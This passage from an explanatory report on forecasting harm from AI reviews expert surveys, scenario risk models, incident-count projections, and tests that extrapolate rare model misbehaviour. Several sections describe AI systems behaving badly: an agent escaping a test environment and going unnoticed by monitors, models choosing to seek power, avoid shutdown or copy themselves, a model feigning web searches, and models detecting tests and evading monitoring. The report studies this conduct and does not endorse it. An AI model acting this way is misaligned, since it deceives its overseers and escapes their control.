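The answer format may have raised the figures further. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in each, and an expert with no idea would put 20 in every box. The highest of the 24 averages was 21.5%, suspiciously close to 20%. LEAP's participants instead gave a probability for a single event, so anyone who thought it very unlikely could easily write 0.1%.

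The assumptions differ too. The Delphi figures in the table apply if nobody introduces new protective measures, while LEAP's participants could allow for whatever they expected governments and companies to do. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks falls to 12%, below LEAP's 16%.

The choice of experts may also matter. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that each expert rated only their own specialities, which may worry them most. In LEAP, the three groups' estimates for the harm event differed by a factor of two, with superforecasters above experts. Changing the question made far more difference, since the same experts gave about 16% for the harm event and 0.3% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. But LEAP did not pick its groups for their opinions. When Rosenberg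 and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed about AI, the two sides' initial estimates were 25% and 0.1%. If the Delphi study attracted mainly worried people, selection could explain a large part of the gap.

The broad definition and the adding up of losses seem the most likely main causes, because they can produce a high figure even when the experts are not especially alarmed. The same two features could make the Delphi figures useful to an insurer deciding how much money to hold against AI-related claims. A health ministry planning for mass casualties should not read the figures as a 21% chance of a million deaths, because nobody asked the experts to estimate that.

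A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could randomly assign half of one group of experts to the Delphi wording and half to LEAP's, and ask everyone for the chance of a million deaths alone. If the two halves agreed about deaths but differed on the original questions, the wording would explain the gap. If both halves put the chance of a million deaths at 10% or more, the gap would be a real disagreement between this group and LEAP's experts about how dangerous the next five years are.

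## How do scenario models estimate the risk of an attack or failure?

The experts and language models on these panels mostly judged an event as a whole. A scenario model instead divides the event into parts, such as the number of attackers and how often they get past each defence, and combines separate estimates of those parts in a formula. The parts can be easier to judge than the whole, and people who disagree can see exactly where they differ. But errors in the estimates compound, and the formula leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of.

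### Scenarios without numbers

Many scenarios are never expressed as a formula. In scenario planning, people test a plan against several plausible futures without first deciding which is most likely. For example, a hospital might find that it could use paper records for a week without computers, whether criminals or a rogue AI agent caused the failure. It doesn't need to know which cause is more likely to make that plan, but it would to value an insurance policy that covers only crime. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, recommends scenario planning partly to identify which questions forecasters should answer.

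Planners usually build scenarios from driving forces, meaning uncertain features of the world that would change what they should do. For example, two forces, such as how soon very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, give nine combinations if each has three possible values. The number grows quickly as planners add forces. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews had 14 forces, which could combine in more than 15 million ways.

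The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 forces and kept nine. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, ruling out an AI arms race between the US and China without automated AI research removes 128 combinations. The team then aimed to group the rest into roughly ten types of future.

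The resulting scenarios don't show how likely each future is. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but large-scale misuse doesn't follow. It says it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures are unlikely. A reader who counted scenarios would wrongly conclude that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than a plain one, even though added details can only lower its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers next year. A fuller version adds that the developer skipped a test, that it was rushing because of a rival's product launch, and that the failure happened at night. If each detail has a 50% chance given the shutdown and the details before it, the probability of the full story is 10% × 0.5³, or about 1.3%. The fuller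 version may still feel more convincing because it explains how the failure happened. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. A company can use this detail to judge at which stage its AI model would help the attacker most. Adding numbers to those elements turns the scenario into a risk model.

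### The formula

For misuse, the usual calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

If an attacker must pass several stages to succeed, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. In the invented example below, AI helps attackers a little at each of five stages and changes nothing else.

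| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of passing each stage | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of passing all five | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Expected successes per year | 62.5 | 155.5 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $62 million |

Raising each stage's chance by a fifth makes the expected damage two and a half times as large.

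Expected damage is an average, not the probability of an event. A 2.5% chance of a single $1 billion attack has an expected damage of $25 million, but a firm would prepare for it quite differently than for a certain loss of $25 million. To make a short-horizon forecast, the modeller has to estimate the chance of at least one success, or of damage above some amount. If one group makes two independent attempts a year, each with a 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − 0.969², or about 6%.

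### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for filling in such a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The modellers combine types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, from which they pick a few that are realistic, common in past records and likely to change with AI.
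2. **Divide each scenario into factors.** They keep splitting until an expert could estimate each part, and they leave out anything an attacker could skip.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. It comes from past incidents and statistics, and a specialist reviews it. To test one reviewer, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.
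4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator here is a measurement of what an AI system can do, usually its result on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark result.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

The fifth step links test results to harm. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely the attacker would be to pass this stage with that system's help. An expert might answer 50%, 52%, 57%, 65% and 75% for the five tasks. When a company later releases a model that solves the third task but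 not the fourth, anyone can use the 57% estimate without consulting the experts again.

This makes the model easy to update, but AI systems don't always master tasks in the ranked order. An expert also has to guess what success on an artificial task implies for a real attack.

The experts answer through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They first study the question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's answers and reasons, and answer again alone. The researchers combine the second set of answers. Each answer includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within that range. Letting experts state that confidence themselves is meant to reduce overconfidence. An answer such as "40% to 75%, best guess 60%, and I'm 80% sure" is enough to draw a curve of probable values.

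The simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers because mixing experts would let pessimistic and optimistic answers partly cancel, and the spread of results would then understate how much the experts disagree.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of them, in which moderately skilled criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small firms. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.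 Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, about 50 sets of estimates in all, and then do so again.

For the other eight models, SaferAI asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. SaferAI used a single round because a second one had not noticeably improved the estimates, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* argues for such substitutes because they are cheap and fast, and can produce thousands of estimates that others can reproduce.

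In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attacks, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they caused.

The largest increase with the systems of October 2025 was for deceptive emails sent by amateurs. This finding deserves extra caution because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. One consists of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws, so the language model had to estimate skill at deception from results on technical tasks.

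In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But part of the decrease came from the shape of its ranges. For factors such as a ransom payment, the method calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $10,000 and limits of $5,000 and $100,000, which gives an average of about $24,000. If the language model raises the best guess to $12,000 but puts the limits at $8,000 and $20,000, the average falls to about $13,000. The estimated harm falls even though the estimate for the typical payment rises, because the new limits exclude very large payments.

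### How far do the language models agree with people?

The ransomware model for small firms allows a direct comparison between a language model's estimates and those of human experts. On the chances of passing each stage, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies its three quantities, these gaps compound. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

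The other eight models may therefore understate the risk, although the nine human experts could be wrong too. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The language model also erred, sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that the system could solve all the easier ones.

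The intervals also differed in width. Murray and colleagues show the middle half of the simulated results. For the human experts, the average lies above this range, which can happen when a few simulated totals are much larger than the rest. If eight simulations give damages of $1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 64 million, the middle half runs from $2 million to $3 million, but the average is $10 million. A reader who planned for damages of only $2 million to $3 million would miss most of the expected damage.

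The humans' estimates had longer tails when the assumed AI system was more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system. The language model's uncertainty did not follow this pattern. Its five invented specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because they were all the same model.

SaferAI states that the results illustrate the method and are not forecasts. They don't give the probability of a particular event by a particular date. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to such a forecast. GovAI asked experts for the probability that at least one computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The experts' median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available.

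To use such an answer as a forecast, someone must also estimate how likely the capability is to become available and use that estimate to weight the two probabilities. The same is true of the AI breakthrough that the NCSC assumed would not happen. GovAI's sample was small, and GovAI warns that all its estimates are highly uncertain.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have long used two kinds of diagram for the same purpose. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its possible causes. An event tree starts from one event and follows its possible consequences.

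In a hypothetical loss-of-control case, an AI agent escapes from a test environment and its developer fails to stop it in time. A fault tree for the escape might list two causes, either of which is enough: a misconfigured network setting (4% over the period) and an unknown flaw that the agent exploits (5%). If the causes are independent, the chance of an escape is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%.

The event tree then starts from the escape. Monitoring detects it 75% of the time, and staff stop the agent in time in 80% of those cases.

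| What happens after an escape | Share of escapes | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and stop it in time | 60% | 5.3% |
| Staff notice but act too late | 15% | 1.3% |
| Nobody notices | 25% | 2.2% |

The chance of a loss-of-control event is the sum of the last two rows, 3.5%. A perfect staff response would lower that chance by 1.3 percentage points, and halving the share of escapes that nobody notices would lower it by about 0.9.

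The method works well for equipment whose parts fail at known rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI is harder to assess because nobody can divide a neural network into components and look up how often each one fails, and because an AI system may fail in a way that no diagram includes. The paper's version of the method keeps the causal chains but uses broad bands of likelihood, such as a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities.

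### Finding unsafe actions without giving probabilities

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, published in June 2026 by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, gives no likelihoods. It studies a hypothetical developer, based on public documents, that lets an AI agent write code for its own systems. The researchers considered SaferAI's approach but did not use it, because there is no accepted way to divide loss of control into stages, there have been no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are still immature. Fault and event trees are also designed to find failures of individual parts, but harm can arise when every part works as intended.

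Their main tool, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, maps who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, for example by coming too late. In one case, the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has already done harm. The decision procedure may have been too slow, or a warning may have been held up before it reached the team. The warning that OpenAI missed in late May 2026 seems to be a similar case.

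A second method compares companies' published safety rules with what a complete system of control would need. This comparison revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the rules specify who may widen an AI system's deployment but not who may narrow it. Companies may have filled such gaps internally.

A third method is to look for safeguards that weaken through ordinary work. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressure for speed drives them all, so several safeguards can weaken at once.

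Carlucci and colleagues argue that probabilities based on public information would give a false impression of precision. This is convincing for catastrophes but weaker for smaller events, such as break-ins by developers' own agents, because the cases disclosed in 2026 allow at least a rough base rate. Their analysis can also improve a numerical model. If a developer's monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff need 20 more to act, an agent that does its damage within 50 minutes will always finish before staff can stop it. A fault tree that only gives monitoring a 5% chance of failing would miss this. Forecasters could therefore use the time between alert and intervention, which Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report to auditors.

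### How errors build up

Modest errors in the stage estimates compound when they all run in the same direction. If the true chance at each stage of the five-stage attack is 0.5 and an expert says 0.6, the forecast is 7.8% when it should be 3.1%. With ten stages, it would be 0.6% instead of 0.1%, about six times too high. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. An expert who says 0.6 for three of the five stages and 0.4 for the other two gets 3.5%, which is nearly right. The errors might all run in the same direction if one person or one language model estimates every stage.

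Multiplying the stage probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the stages depend on one another and the estimates ignore this. Suppose half of all firms have weak defences, and attackers pass each of five stages 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and attackers pass each stage 10% of the time. The average at every stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 3.1%. But attackers succeed against 59% of the weak firms and almost none of the strong ones, so the true success rate across all firms is about 30%.

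SaferAI addresses this by asking experts for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before. In this example the right answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to the correct 30%. The later figures are higher because an attacker who has got through one stage is probably facing a weak firm. The method is sound if experts adjust their answers in this way, but they can easily forget to, and 50% would look reasonable for any stage on its own.

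Dependence between alternative routes instead lowers the chance that at least one of them works, as correlation did for the 18 risks in the Delphi study.

The other factors can also depend on one another. A higher chance of success, for example, should attract more attackers. If AI raised the chance of success from 3.1% to 7.8%, the damage would be two and a half times as large. If that also doubled the number of groups, the damage would be five times as large. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link. Statistical tools called copulas can represent such links, but the modellers left them out for simplicity.

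### What the models leave out

Every scenario model omits some routes to harm. Modellers can allow for this with a "leak" term, an added probability that the event happens in a way they haven't described, but SaferAI set it to zero. For an unlikely event, the omitted routes can matter more than the modelled ones. If an attacker who fails by the modelled route has a 5% chance of succeeding by another, the overall chance of success is 1 − 0.969 × 0.95, or about 8%, instead of the modelled 3.1%.

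Other simplifications push the estimate in different directions.

| Simplification in the cyber models | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| No unlisted routes | Too low |
| Rare, enormous losses left to the experts' intuition | Too low |
| Attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system | Too high |
| Defenders don't respond | Too high |

The modellers defend the last two by arguing that determined users can still get around AI companies' safeguards and that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both conditions could change during the forecast period. The table doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low.

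In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about SaferAI's work, a critic raised a more basic objection, guessing that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than the modelling. Krys, one of the modellers, acknowledged that relying on only two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation. Some experts had complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the stage they were supposed to estimate. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, such as more realistic tests and incident records.

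The methodology paper itself gives some support to the critic. Someone who estimates a whole phase of an attack can draw on knowledge of how such phases usually turn out, including by routes that nobody has written down. If modellers divide the phase into parts, their estimate leaves out those routes. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different parts, so that multiplying their estimates gives a probability that matches no possible attack. The case for dividing is strongest when people need to know where to intervene, or when records exist for the parts but not for the whole. When someone only needs the probability of one event, asking experts for it directly takes less work, and a large gap between their answer and the model's would be a reason to look for a missing route.

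SaferAI's modellers recognise that agreement between the two would still not show that either was right. They propose to publish predictions before trials that measure uplift, such as the one reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). One of their models also implies that each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain kind once AI systems can solve all the tasks in the benchmark of real software flaws. The modellers expect security companies to be able to see this increase in their own data. If AI systems reach that level and the companies see no increase, the model will need revising.

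## Can incident records and tests of a model be extrapolated?

SaferAI's scenario models use past incidents and test results, but experts have to judge what these imply for future harm. Other forecasters leave out most of that judgement and extrapolate directly from the data. Some project the number of recorded incidents in future years. Others measure how often a model misbehaves in tests and project the result to the much larger number of tasks it will do after release.

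### How an event becomes a recorded incident

Counts of incidents often start from the AI Incident Database, which is public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it fits the definition. They group reports of the same event into one incident, so a fraud with thousands of victims can count the same as a single wrongful arrest. The editors record public allegations and do not rule on every factual claim.

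By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). That number depends partly on how hard people look for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, and one person has compiled about half of all its reports.

The editors also add to the rules for inclusion over time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of "issues", reports that did not meet the criteria, often because no harmful event had happened yet. If the editors started counting issues as incidents, the total would jump even if harmful events had not become more common.

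Other trackers use different criteria for what counts as an incident. If an AI agent starts deleting a hospital's records and staff stop it in time, the event can enter the AI Incident Database as a near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would not count it as an incident, because its definition requires actual harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of each incident, but it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so similar trends in the two would not independently confirm each other.

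### A projection for 2030

A statistical model from January 2026, which began as a hackathon project, projects that the database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, equivalent to growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. The database recorded 233 incidents for 2024.

The modellers used incidents from the 1990s to 2025. Reports keep arriving after a year ends, so they scaled up the unfinished latest year using the usual monthly pattern of reporting. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. Recorded incidents began rising faster around 2021, so the modellers let the growth rate change there. In its simplest form, such a model is

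expected incidents in year *t* = exp(α + β*t* + γ × max(0, *t* − 2021)),

where β sets the growth rate before 2021 and β + γ the rate afterwards. They also gave recent years extra weight. A second regression divided the total among seven kinds of risk, with the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety. Finally, they ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten. The figures of 6 and 11 are presumably the ends of this interval.

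The modellers tested the method by fitting it to earlier years and predicting the counts for 2022 to 2024. They compared these predictions with a baseline that carried the recent average forward. The model did not beat this baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is weak support for the method, because a flat average is easy to beat when numbers are growing. A fairer baseline would have repeated the latest growth rate. The modellers also presumably chose 2021 as the turning point after seeing the later surge.

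The interval has been tested even less. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 233, about 95% of years would have between 203 and 263. Real counts vary much more because growth rates change and editors join and leave. The modellers sensibly used their errors for 2022 to 2024 to tune the interval's width, so those years cannot also show whether it is wide enough. Nobody has tested the method five years ahead.

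### More harm or more reports?

The number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone reports × share of those that editors accept.

If actual incidents double while the share reported rises from 5% to 15%, recorded incidents rise sixfold, which is the low end of the projection. They would also rise sixfold if six times as many people used AI while each person's risk and the share reported stayed the same. The database doesn't show which of these happened, because it records neither the number of users nor the number of unreported cases.

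Reporting could easily change that much by 2030. New laws require companies to report some incidents, journalists take more interest in AI after a scandal, and companies get better at searching their own logs. Some harm comes to light only because a person happens to notice it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The modellers acknowledge that they forecast recorded incidents rather than harm, and suggest using the amount of media coverage to estimate how much of the growth comes from better detection.

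Another check would be to count only events that are hard to miss, such as deaths that a coroner attributes to an AI system. If those grew as fast as the total, better reporting would be a less likely explanation for the increase.

Even a perfect count of all incidents would be a poor guide to rare, severe ones. Suppose 230 of a year's 233 incidents are scams that use fake videos, and three are break-ins by AI agents. If only break-ins grow eightfold, the total rises by just 9%, whereas if only scams do, it rises almost eightfold. A forecast for break-ins therefore has to be based on the three break-ins, and for a kind of event that has never happened, there is no count to extrapolate.

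The projection is more useful for planning workloads. A regulator that investigates every recorded misuse incident needs to know whether to expect 300 or 2,000, regardless of whether the growth comes from more harm or more reporting.

### From a thousand test queries to a billion

Tests of a model avoid the reporting problem because the developer sees every answer. But a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send leading models billions of queries a day. So a dangerous answer that never appears in the test may still appear soon after release.

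Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to bridge this gap. A query that gets a refusal today might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. A developer can measure it even if the model refused every time in the ordinary test. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Collect test queries that resemble the ones users will send, and estimate *p* for each.
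2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

In the paper, the formula in the last step has the opposite sign for *b*, apparently by mistake. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The highest values of many random quantities follow one of three distributions, and the line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

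In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1%. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 queries, *Q* is about −1.36, so the worst query should have a *p* of about 2%. Someone who sent that query 50 times would have roughly a 64% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

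Small errors in the slope matter more the further the line extends. In the example, −log *p* for the worst query falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in queries. The table shows what happens if the true figure is 20% or 30% instead.

| Number of queries | Worst query, 20% fall | Worst query, 25% fall | Worst query, 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
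| 1 billion | 16% | 29% | 44% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models. For misuse, they had a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

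If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than 3,000. These errors matter less than their size suggests because most of the probabilities were tiny. Predicting one in a billion when the truth is one in a million makes little difference for a model with a few thousand users. It is also fairly reassuring that the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

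They also tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. This time they varied the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method, when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so these results may not carry over to an agent doing real work.

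The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. They may be right, but the last row of the table is a millionfold extrapolation that nobody has checked.

The method also forecasts in numbers of queries rather than dates, so a short-horizon forecast requires predicting how much people will use the model. Suppose one in 10 million relevant queries will produce a certain harmful answer and users send a million such queries a month. The chance of at least one harmful answer in six months is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If users send twice as many queries, the chance is 70%.

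### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test more like real use by starting from real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that OpenAI has begun using before releases. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI repeats the check on real conversations to measure the forecast's accuracy.

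The full results are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

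The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Copying the previous model's rates would probably produce a high correlation too. When Williams and colleagues compared the two methods, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better.

The simulation did better where behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer than last month's rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which group a behaviour belongs to. Still, the simulation gives some warning of a change, which last month's rate can't do.

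The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI says it can reduce.

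Models can't easily tell the simulation from real conversations, which is an advantage over ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of the ordinary tests. This matters for cases like the hospital's appointment system, where the forecast depended on whether a model misbehaves only because it detects that it is being tested.

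Agents are harder to simulate because each action changes what the agent sees next. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to enough background material, including the original code, a checker could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The total number of flags could still rise if the company gave Astra more than twice as many tasks.

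Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's claims about ordinary chat.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones. In principle, a developer could estimate the rate of such failures by fitting a tail distribution to the replayed conversations, as Jones and colleagues do with test queries, but the estimate would combine the errors of both methods.

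### Predicting loss of control from smaller tests

No developer has many real loss-of-control cases to replay. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether short, inexpensive tests can predict what a model does in long simulated tasks where it could cause harm. They use 29 tests to score each model from 0 to 1 on three factors: unwanted motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to escape monitoring. The overall score is the product of the three, so a model that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.12. They multiply the scores because they think control is at risk only when all three factors are present.

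They then tested 13 models in sealed environments on 20 scenarios, each with 20 variants, for 400 cases in total. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out a specified harmful action and the monitor didn't catch it. Models with higher overall scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The score was worse at predicting which model would fail in which scenario, where the correlation was 0.57, enough to account for about a third of the variation.

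The first figure is uncertain because it rests on 13 models. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95, which is too narrow because five of the models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also built each scenario around a combination of the traits that their short tests measure, so the test results should match behavior in the scenarios more closely than behavior in unplanned situations. They report correlations among the models they studied but no prediction errors for new models. A stronger test would be to publish a predicted failure rate for a model before running it through the scenarios.

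General ability did not explain why some models failed more often than others. GPT-5.2 failed fairly rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro, which has similar abilities, failed more often. A forecaster who raised their estimate of loss-of-control risk whenever a more capable model came out would have missed this difference.

The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but they are not probabilities; one of the Qwen models failed in 32% of cases. That 32% isn't a forecast for real use either, because it applies only to these scenarios, and the instructions in some of them push the model towards the harmful action. Forecasting real events would require knowing how often agents face such situations at work, and nobody has published that figure. For now, the scores can help a company decide which of two models to watch more closely.

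### What has to stay the same

Every method here assumes that future users, tools and models will resemble those in the data. The model of incident counts assumes that growth will continue and that new policies won't change it. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this problem. They replayed old and new conversations with GPT-5.4, and the difference between the two changed their estimates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is encouraging for a developer that releases a slightly better chatbot every few months, but they warn that the result is not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do.

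Suppose a developer gives its chatbot control of a web browser and a command line for the first time. It could replay a million old chats and find that the model never broke into another computer, because it had no means of reaching one. That count would be accurate for the old product but wouldn't help forecast break-ins by the new one. The developer would have to simulate the new tools, or release them to a small group first and forecast from what happens there. Early users may be more careful than later ones, so the developer should redo the forecast each time it gives more people access.

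## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Most forecasts of harm from AI can't be scored yet because they still have years to run. Researchers therefore use three tests. They score the few forecasts of harmful events that have resolved, they score forecasts of AI capabilities that should make harm more likely, and they check whether a forecasting method works on other subjects, such as share prices. The first test is the most relevant but has the least evidence, since only a handful of published questions about harm from AI seem to have resolved, nearly all of them as no. A few dozen forecasts of capabilities have resolved, many about the same few benchmarks. On other subjects, a single forecasting system may answer hundreds of questions.

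Even the large tests on other subjects give conflicting results. ForecastBench suggests that the best AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, but professional forecasters stayed ahead in Metaculus's contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the AI systems' average deficit at 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in four successive quarters, ending in mid-2025. Only the 8.9-point deficit could easily be due to chance. The models in those contests are now old. Neither result shows whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to rare disasters.

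### Why it takes so long to score forecasts of harm

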